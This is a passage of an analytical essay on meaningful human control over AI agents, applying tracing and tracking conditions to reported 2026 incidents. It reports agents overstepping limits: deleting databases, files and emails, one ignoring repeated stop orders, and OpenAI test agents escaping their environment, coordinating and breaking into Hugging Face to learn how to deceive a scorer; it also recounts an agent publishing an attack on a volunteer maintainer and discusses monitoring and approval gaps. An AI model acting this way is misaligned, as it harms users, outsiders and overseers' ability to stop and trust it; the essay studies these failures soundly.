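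It is harder to tell whether Cursor broke a promise to Crane. He quotes its documentation as saying that its guardrails "can stop" commands that would damage production environments, but "can" leaves open whether they did so in his set-up. American Legal Blogger says that the agent's configuration did not require anyone to approve destructive commands, and suggests that whoever installed Cursor may have trusted it too much. Crane replies that he had written explicit safety rules and followed the vendors' advice. A commenter on Hacker News reports that Crane also claimed on X that the agent was in Plan Mode, but does not believe him. If the agent was in Plan Mode, Cursor's product failed to do what Cursor advertised. If Crane had let the agent run commands unattended, Cursor could answer that he had given up the protection himself.

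Anthropic had trained the model but could not see PocketOS's files or Railway's rules for tokens. Its staff were, however, better placed than anyone to find out how often Opus 4.6 would look for another credential when it was blocked. Crane stressed that he had paid for the best model on the market. Opus 4.6 was not a cheap model, though Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 eight days before the deletion. He left the question of the model's share of responsibility for a later article.

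Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have explained publicly what it thought it owed PocketOS. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. Leib quoted no reply from either, but wrote that ABC News had asked both for comment.

Railway had most of the information that Crane lacked. Its staff had decided what an account token could do, and they had built both the dashboard that delayed deletions for 48 hours and the API that did not. By Crane's account, customers had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab explains that the API worked as it did because other companies' automated scripts relied on it to carry out any command that came with a valid token. The design rests on the assumption that whoever sends a command knows what it will do. The programmers in the weapons example make a similar assumption about the commanders.

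Even within Railway, knowledge seems to have been uneven. Cooper, the person most likely to answer for its product, was apparently surprised that it allowed the deletion. Crane quotes his first reaction as being that such a deletion should not be possible and that Railway had automated tests for this. Cooper later told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an old route into the system that lacked the delay.

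Cooper did accept part of the responsibility, since Railway restored the data and changed the API. In May 2026, Railway was less accommodating to the customer who had emptied a database with Prisma's command, although PocketOS's deletion had also begun with a valid command from the customer's own computer. Perhaps Railway felt more responsible for PocketOS because its API had lacked a delay. The 6.8 million views of Crane's post may also have made Railway more accommodating.

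### Who could have understood

If tracing requires a person who actually understood both things, PocketOS closely resembles the example of the programmers and commanders. Crane knew that he would have to answer for his customers' data, but he overestimated how well he was protected. Some of Railway's engineers must have known what the token and the API allowed, but they had no reason to think about Crane's agent in particular.

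The definition is more lenient, because it also accepts someone who "is in the position to understand". By that standard, it is not obvious why the weapons example contains a gap. The programmers could surely work out that others might blame them, and the commanders could ask for training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are not quite consistent here. When they discuss the example, the person they look for need only be in a position to appreciate the machine's limits, but must actually be aware that others will attribute its behaviour to them. They also say that a strict legal duty does not put a system under control if commanders, for lack of training and experience, do not feel that its actions are their own.

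Crane had that awareness, so the result depends on whether he could have understood what the agent was able to do. There is a good case that he could. Railway's documentation included the sentence about backups, narrower levels of access existed, and customers had complained openly about tokens. Crane's post is evidence that this information was accessible, since he collected most of it within about 30 hours, while his company was in crisis. He also didn't need to foresee the whole accident to prevent or limit the damage. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it allowed. If he had known where the backups were, he could have kept a recent copy elsewhere and lost hours of data instead of months.

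On the other hand, information is much easier to find once an accident has shown where to look. Before the deletion, nothing about a token for web domains suggested that it had anything to do with storage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of six matters that a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. They include the weapon's range and accuracy, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that requiring commanders to assess all this would make them able to do so in practice. The founder of a small company who connects an agent to a hosting service faces a similar list, which includes the agent's accounts, tokens and instructions, the files it can read, and what happens to backups after a deletion.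 The companies behind the agent and the hosting service change these details from month to month, and they, rather than the founder, have the staff to keep track.

Being "in a position to understand" a fact has to mean that a person could learn it with reasonable effort, given what is at stake, and had some reason to look. If publishing the fact were always enough, companies could meet the tracing condition by adding a page to their documentation. Hardly any product would then fail the condition, and it would do nothing to make harm less likely.

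On this reading, Crane was in a position to know about the backups. Other businesses depended on his data, and anyone in that role has reason to ask where the copies are and to try restoring one. Responsibility for the token is less clear. People who store tokens should know what access they give, as many on Hacker News insisted. But Railway admits that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required. By its own account, then, Railway fell short of a designer's duty to let users check a system without undue difficulty, which shifts some of the responsibility for the token from Crane to Railway.

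Crane compares himself to a driver who has paid for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison is fair insofar as he relied on protections the companies had advertised. A Hacker News commenter made the same point about Amazon's storage service, saying that customers can't check Amazon's figures on how rarely it loses data and at some point have to trust the vendor. But the comparison is weaker for the backups, because Railway's manual said that deleting the volume would delete them. It is also weaker for the token, because no one had sold it to Crane as a limited one.

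Cooper meets the lenient standard more easily than Crane. He could have asked his engineers at any time which routes into the system lacked the delay, and the chief executive of a hosting company knows that customers will blame the company for lost data. The tracing condition was met only narrowly at PocketOS and more clearly at Railway, so there was no responsibility gap in the sense of having nobody to hold responsible.

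However, this result concerns blame after the event, and tracing is also meant to prevent harm. On 24 April, Crane had every motive to prevent the deletion but didn't know there was anything to prevent. The engineers who maintained the API could have added the delay in advance, as they did within days of the deletion, but nobody had made it urgent. Potential knowledge is enough to justify criticising someone, but none of these people would have acted without actual knowledge.

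### An outage inside Amazon

Knowledge can be divided the same way within one company. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had suffered a 13-hour disruption in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Employees told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

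Amazon disputed the story. It acknowledged an interruption but attributed it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the problem affected only a tool customers use to track their spending, in a single region. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand.

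Both sides could be right about the facts. Amazon explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the employees describe its decision to do so. Wrongly set permissions do not explain that decision. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted a live system to fix a fault, but most would have thought of the customers first, or at least asked a colleague. Amazon's reply therefore does little to show that Kiro tracked the relevant reasons.

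"User error" also means something different here than in Crane's case, because the user worked for Amazon, which made the agent. Amazon could not pass the responsibility to a customer or a supplier. But tracing requires a person, and "broader than expected" implies that whoever expected narrower permissions did not know what Kiro could do. The person who set the permissions could have known, but may not have realised that an agent would act with them.

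After the incident, Amazon required a second person to review access to production systems. The reviewer can give the engineer accountable for the change the missing knowledge, provided the reviewer understands what the agent could do with the access and doesn't assume the engineer has already checked.

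## Users who could not step in

Jer Crane could not prevent the deletion of his database because he did not know it was coming. In February 2026, Summer Yue saw an AI agent deleting her email but could not make it stop, even though she told it to. Yue directs work at Meta Superintelligence Labs on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

Tracing is meant to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, but both parts of the formal condition are about what a person understands. Someone could therefore meet the condition as written and still have no way to intervene.

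### Four messages to a running agent

Yue described the incident on X, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his blog. She was running OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues tested, on her Mac mini and following it from her phone. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue ran to the computer and, as she later told the agent, "killed all the processes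 on the host". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. A log containing the summary would show whether she was right.

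Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't explain well why the agent continued. Yue sent her orders to stop during the deletion, so they were the newest text in the conversation, not the oldest. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its run, so that the model didn't receive them while it was deleting, or the model may have received them and carried on. The agent later admitted violating her instruction and promised not to do it again, but she had already told it what it had done, so the admission doesn't show which explanation is right.

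The tracking condition was not met either way, because the agent responded to Yue's wish for a tidier inbox but not to her wish to decide what to delete.

### What training could have changed

Many people found it striking that this could happen to a safety specialist, and one reader asked Yue whether she had done it intentionally. She had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and she had come to trust it with small tasks.

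If compaction was the cause, those weeks of testing provided almost no evidence of how the agent would handle her real inbox. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the agent could have passed any number of trials there without facing the situation in which it failed. Training could teach users to test an agent on something as large and messy as the real task.

Training could also have taught the simpler precaution of connecting the agent with a token that does not allow deletion. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read access to email alone. With such a token, a lost instruction would have done no harm, and she could have granted more access once she had approved a list.

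Both lessons concern decisions that users make before the agent starts. Once the agent was running, Yue could see that something was wrong and knew what she wanted, but she had no way to stop it from where she was. A message in a chat window is only another instruction to the model, which may not follow it, just as Replit's agent broke the freeze. A dependable stop command has to work in the harness, which can end the run whatever the model does next, and user training cannot provide one.

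Yue probably met the tracing condition as written. She knew that agents can disregard instructions, she could have learned about compaction, and she could expect to answer for what happened to her own correspondence. But her understanding had no effect on the agent for at least three minutes.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds, leaving him less time to react than Yue had. He or someone else later deleted the post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents the file deletion as an allegation, and the other reports are based on the same post, so nobody has independently confirmed it.

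InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says the developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. He told Claude to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the folders holding his working files. While clearing out the test environment, Claude followed the pointers and deleted files in those folders. It deleted roughly 55,550 files in total, of which it was supposed to remove about 7,300.

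This looks like a factual mistake similar to the one Claude Opus 5 made with the live database. Claude apparently mistook the pointers for ordinary folders. It then wrote to the developer by name, telling him to stop and read because it had broken something.

He could hardly have limited the damage by watching. The agent went through 48,218 files in 103 seconds, an average of about 468 a second. At that rate, if he had noticed the problem and stopped the agent within ten seconds, he would still have lost about 4,700 files. A single command deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so there was no series of actions to interrupt.

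A confirmation step might not have helped either. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, Claude had written the faulty clean-up script itself. A request to run a clean-up script in a test environment sounds harmless, and the mistake was in how the script treated 614 folders. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, describes the same problem. Approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the files, so a user who approves `python3 setup.py` has approved whatever that script contains.

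Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). Like other collections of incidents, this one can't show how often review succeeds.

The deletion also destroyed the project's Git history, which might otherwise have allowed the developer to restore the files. Commenters on Reddit harshly criticized him for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub before giving an agent access to his work. Such a copy would have protected him however fast the agent acted. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions offers similar protection.

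### A television season and a disputed agent

*TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had erased the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, many hundreds of days of work, beyond recovery. TV4, the broadcaster, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said that it did not know of any AI involvement.

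TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon went further, attributing the loss to the "human factor" and a backup that had not worked (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and the premiere moved to 2027. Five days after the first reports, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) treated the story as denied.

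This is not an established agent incident, but Lindqvist's denial is narrower than Priestley's headline. She ruled out an AI agent "that acted independently", which, as Landymore points out, doesn't exclude AI altogether. If an editor had asked an agent to free up disk space and it had deleted too much, one person might call that human error and another a rogue agent. TV4 was also speaking about a server it didn't own, and the production company, Mastiff, would know more.

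Whichever account is true, the deletion would have set work back by only a few hours or days if the backup had worked. Somebody at the production company was presumably responsible for checking that it did.

### What users approve

For a long time, Claude Code asked users to approve each command by default so that they could intervene before any harm occurred. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so these figures don't prove that users were careless.

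To find out whether people were checking permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But fatigue from the session can't explain why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the beginning. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have trusted the machine's output over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias, or not cared much about a test environment that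 held none of their own work. People with something to lose would probably do better, though it is hard to say how much.

Anthropic tested the same commands on its "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so combining the two checks would have blocked 943. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result. Willison, who usually worries about the security of coding agents, accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions does not make those actions safe, but he objected that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

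The automatic check did worse in an earlier test on real behaviour. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise overwriting its history.

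### Feeling in control

Professional testers might approve dangerous commands because commands are hard to read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry plain descriptions instead. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of supervising it:

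| How people supervised the agent | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passed some actions and referred the rest to them | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. The reason is unclear, and Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment. Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may want it, and nobody in the simulation could lose real money.

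Participants reported a high degree of control under all three designs. Their ratings did not differ reliably between designs, even though the level of protection did, so feeling in control is poor evidence of having control.

### When users stop approving each step

Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

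More experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that the more experienced users had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common purpose was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by complaining that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most interruptions therefore seem to steer the work, and it is unclear how many prevented harm. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted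 more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

Yue's case also shows that a user is "in a position to intervene" only if they notice the problem before the harm is complete and have a working stop command. Yue noticed the problem but had no such command at hand. The developer with the 48,000 files probably had one, since Claude Code lets users interrupt it, but he would have had only seconds to use it.

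### The user's choice or the designer's

One could argue that users who stop checking are responsible for what follows because they gave up control knowingly, like a drunk driver who chose to drink while sober. The setting that turns off Claude Code's permission prompts is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so nobody who types it can say there was no warning.

Others blame the design. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether its steps are safe and foreseeing the consequences. If people cannot do all this for hours, responsibility lies with whoever built a product that relies on them to do it.

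The comparison with the drunk driver works for people who deliberately switch the prompts off, particularly if they could have run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. Anthropic admits that sandboxes take work to maintain, but the alternatives to driving drunk are also inconvenient. The comparison fails for people who leave the prompts on and gradually stop reading them. They never make a clear-headed decision to stop paying attention, and Yan's participants suggest that they may not notice they are losing control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and so is not evidence of what users want. For the same reasons, repeated approval is weak evidence that users have accepted responsibility for the result.

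Yue was still checking the agent's work. She had asked it to wait, was following what it did, and objected within minutes. Her one questionable choice was to give the agent the ability to delete when she wanted only suggestions, and someone in her job had more reason than most to doubt that it would keep following an instruction. She had also installed open-source software on her own computer, which made her the deployer as well as the user. She therefore shares responsibility for the deletion starting. The people who designed how OpenClaw handles messages during a run bear more of the responsibility for the deletion continuing after she said "Do not do that", unless she overlooked a stop command that would have worked from her phone.

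The developer in the 48,000-file case had given a sensible instruction, and no amount of attention would have saved most of his files. He is responsible for the loss being permanent, because he chose not to keep a remote copy. If the deletion happened as he described, Anthropic is more plausibly responsible for the deletion itself. The company lists "honest mistakes" about how far an action's effects reach among the four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, so it understood this type of error. Auto mode might not have caught this one. As Anthropic first described it, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their results, so it might have lacked the information to identify the folders as pointers.

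If an agent did erase the Swedish season, neither argument about tired users applies, because whoever gave it access to the server made only one decision, presumably with time to think. That person could also have tested the backup first.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes AI search and browsing tools, now identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. A company that knows this and still relies on dozens of prompts an hour can't shift responsibility to a user just because the user clicked to approve a command. Before anyone had measured the problem, a company might have believed that a prompt before each command gave users control.

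Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. This moves most of the checking from users to Anthropic's own model. It also moves much of the responsibility for what the model misses to Anthropic, because users who never touched the setting did not choose auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in a test, but they seem to review more critically when an agent asks them about a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

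## Harm to people who had delegated nothing

Lemkin, Fowler, Crane and Yue had each chosen to use the agent that went wrong. The people who arrived to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion had made no such choice, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS. Crane also wanted their bookings to survive, but outsiders are worse off when their interests conflict with the agent's task. They can't restrict the agent's permissions or refuse to approve its actions, and they may not know an agent is involved.

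In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In February 2026, an agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Neither victim had asked an agent to do anything. Whether these agents met the tracking condition depends partly on whether an agent has to respond to the reasons of people outside the chain or only to those of the people who built and deployed it.

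### Motivating and normative reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On the standard account, it is a belief and a desire that together cause the action. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts for or against an action, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

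This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons. Someone can be just as wrong about whether to turn right at the next junction as about a plan for their whole career.

Several writers on meaningful human control treat reasons as intentions, plans or anything else that motivates people. Veluwenkamp argues that they should mean normative reasons instead:

1. The tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, such as Fischer and Ravizza's.
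2. Those theories excuse people who cannot respond to reasons, for instance because of an irresistible addiction.
3. An addict responds very well to motivating reasons, namely the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will produce it. What she can't respond to is the normative reasons to stop.
4. The theories must therefore be about normative reasons, and so must a tracking condition that relies on them.

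The third step is persuasive, since the addict would otherwise count as fully in control.

If Veluwenkamp is right, an agent has to take outsiders into account. It has a reason not to break into a computer whose owner has not agreed to a security test, even if the person running the agent doesn't care. But it need not do whatever outsiders want. A burglar would prefer a home-security agent not to call the police, but that is no reason for the agent to stay silent.

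### When everyone has the same reason

Veluwenkamp then raises a difficulty for his own reading. Some reasons depend on who has them, and philosophers call these agent-relative ("agent" here means a person who acts). If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, the reason is mine and not yours. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has it too. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise happiness, makes all moral reasons agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues that this is incompatible with the usual understanding of meaningful human control:

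- **Premise 1:** An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
- **Premise 2:** The tracking condition plays an important role in settling who that is.
- **Premise 3:** If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
- **Conclusion:** Meaningful human control, so understood, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

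He supports the first premise by separating two worries about autonomous weapons. One is that nobody is responsible for an unjust killing, and the other is that somebody is responsible but we can't find out who. A good account should deal with both. If it said only that a weapon is under control when it always minimises casualties, we would still have no idea whom to hold responsible after an unjust killing.

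For the second premise, he cites supporters of the theory, such as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who write that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who controls it. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person to an action without a direct causal link.

The third premise concerns cases where several people have the same reason. A self-driving car that slows down near a school responds to a reason that its passenger, its designer and everyone else share, so its behaviour can't show which of them is in control.

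Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would have to reject many popular moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. Or they could give up the second premise, and use tracking to judge whether a system responds to the right reasons and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. He finds the last option the most plausible.

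The difficulty matters less when a system fails. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has ignored a reason that everybody had, so we can say that tracking failed without deciding whose reason it was. We still have to find out who is responsible, which we can't infer from the failure alone.

### Whether a role makes the reason yours

Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role can turn a shared reason into her own. Perhaps everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, but the head of the research group has to protect these manuscripts because she belongs to this institution, and she has to make time for these students because she supervises them. A secretary agent that responds to such considerations is tracking reasons she has because of her roles. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their theory to agents that work for someone with such a role.

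Unlike the students and the institution, strangers have no existing relationship with her, so the theory can protect them only if it includes roles that carry duties to people in general. Baum and colleagues mention drivers, who must guard against collisions. Drivers owe this duty to everyone on the road, even without any agreement between them. If running an AI agent is like driving, the reply also covers strangers.

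However, the reply doesn't fully restore the second premise. Suppose an agent finds a stranger's password and leaves it alone. The model's developer, the agent product's maker and the user all have roles that give them reason to want this. The agent's restraint fits all three roles equally well, so it can't show which party controls the agent. Baum and colleagues expect several parties to have duties of their own and regard the resulting abundance of responsibility as a manageable problem. That seems right, but then the roles identify who is responsible, and tracking adds little. Their position ends up close to the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

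### What OpenAI's agents pursued

The reply should work best where one party holds most of the roles. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July 2026 that its own models were behind a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed five days earlier. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, and the agents had left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI had trained the models, built the software around them, chosen the test and started the runs, with no customer involved. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, which it did not name. They used two of these accounts to support the attack and only read data in the other two.

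The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, evaluation groups that OpenAI had asked to investigate, found instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents' written reasoning showed concern that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

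OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had read online that it checked whether an agent had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's own version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Like Claude Opus 5 with the live database, the agents therefore had a fact wrong, but correcting it would have removed only their motive for this particular attack. They also ignored that OpenAI did not want to attack another company, and that it ran the test to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, a purpose that a faked result defeats. They responded to a proximal reason, passing the test, at the expense of the distal reason for running it.

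In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the AI safety researcher Philip Torr calls this a problem of "misspecified goals" and compares AI systems to a genie that requires people to word their wishes exactly. That description fits the scoring, which gave the agents an incentive to cheat. It fits the attack on an outside company less well, because some agents wrote down the limit they were about to cross. One noted that the task was to exploit the assigned target and "not external HF", meaning Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything.

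Other agents refused to take part, including one that described what its peers were doing as "clearly unethical". METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. The other 500 did not necessarily refuse for moral reasons, and OpenAI chose which messages to quote. Still, the agents wrote the quoted reasoning before they acted, which suggests that at least some of them recognized a reason not to harm an outsider and that a few acted differently because of it.

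A proper test of tracking requires repeated trials, and OpenAI later ran something close to that. It measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym under different conditions. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. The model's training was therefore only part of the cause, because the same model tracked the relevant reasons far better in a different system.

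OpenAI's technical report does not include the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini points out. Those instructions would help show whether the agents disobeyed an explicit limit or were never given one. On Veluwenkamp's reading, tracking failed either way, because Hugging Face's ownership of its systems was a reason not to attack them, even if nobody had mentioned it.

### What people at OpenAI knew

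OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to trace the attack to their own agents.

According to OpenAI, an internal team had already seen an agent exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, when it was not allowed to. In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the security team responded. But the leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI fixed the problems the team had found and resumed the tests. As in the PocketOS case, the people making the decision lacked information that another group had, although here both groups worked for the same company.

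OpenAI had also deliberately switched off protections to measure the most its models could do, because it can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to. This was a good reason to remove refusals, but not to stop monitoring. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but did not run it on these tests. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that checking such logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

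OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident with this type of behaviour in mind, but even a weaker monitor might have done better than none.

The people at OpenAI who approved the restart probably met the tracing condition, because they were in a position to understand both the risk and that outsiders would blame OpenAI if its agents attacked someone. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and nobody there seems to have foreseen the particular way out, but they didn't need to. They were testing hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than usual, on agents that had already reached the internet at least once. The people who approved the restart could have asked what the other team had seen.

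It is harder to identify a particular person. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must raise concerns, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that these responsibilities had been unclear. Which department failed makes little difference to outsiders, but it matters for tracing because tracing requires a person.

The role-based reply works well in this case. A laboratory that grows dangerous viruses has a duty to its neighbours because of the work it has taken on, and a company that tests how well AI agents can attack computers has a similar duty. Since OpenAI was both developer and deployer, it could not argue that the duty belonged to another company.

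### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI did not blame anyone else. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its models' behaviour had fallen well short of what it wanted. It was less consistent about its own staff. The technical report, as Forlini quotes it, says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the blog post OpenAI published the same day says they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that somebody ought to have acted, not just that an opportunity was missed.

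At a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff repeatedly said that the agents had acted in ways the company "did not intend". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue also strongly believes there was "no malicious intent", although Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The lack of intent distinguishes OpenAI from a criminal who hacks a company for profit, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

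OpenAI's changes fit the charge of carelessness better than the denial of intent. It restricted access to the research model that had done most of the damage, required monitoring of written reasoning in all tests where comparably capable models use tools, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The blog post says that companies must keep their systems "under meaningful human control". OpenAI did not meet that standard, because its agents failed to track the company's reasons for days while the people who could have stopped them did not know.

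### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib depends on volunteers, who have to review a growing number of code contributions written by AI. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change to make the software faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

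The main evidence is *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog. It describes the agent's article as an 1,100-word rant meant to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh also had a record of the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's volunteers work. The record showed the agent acting at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours into that period.

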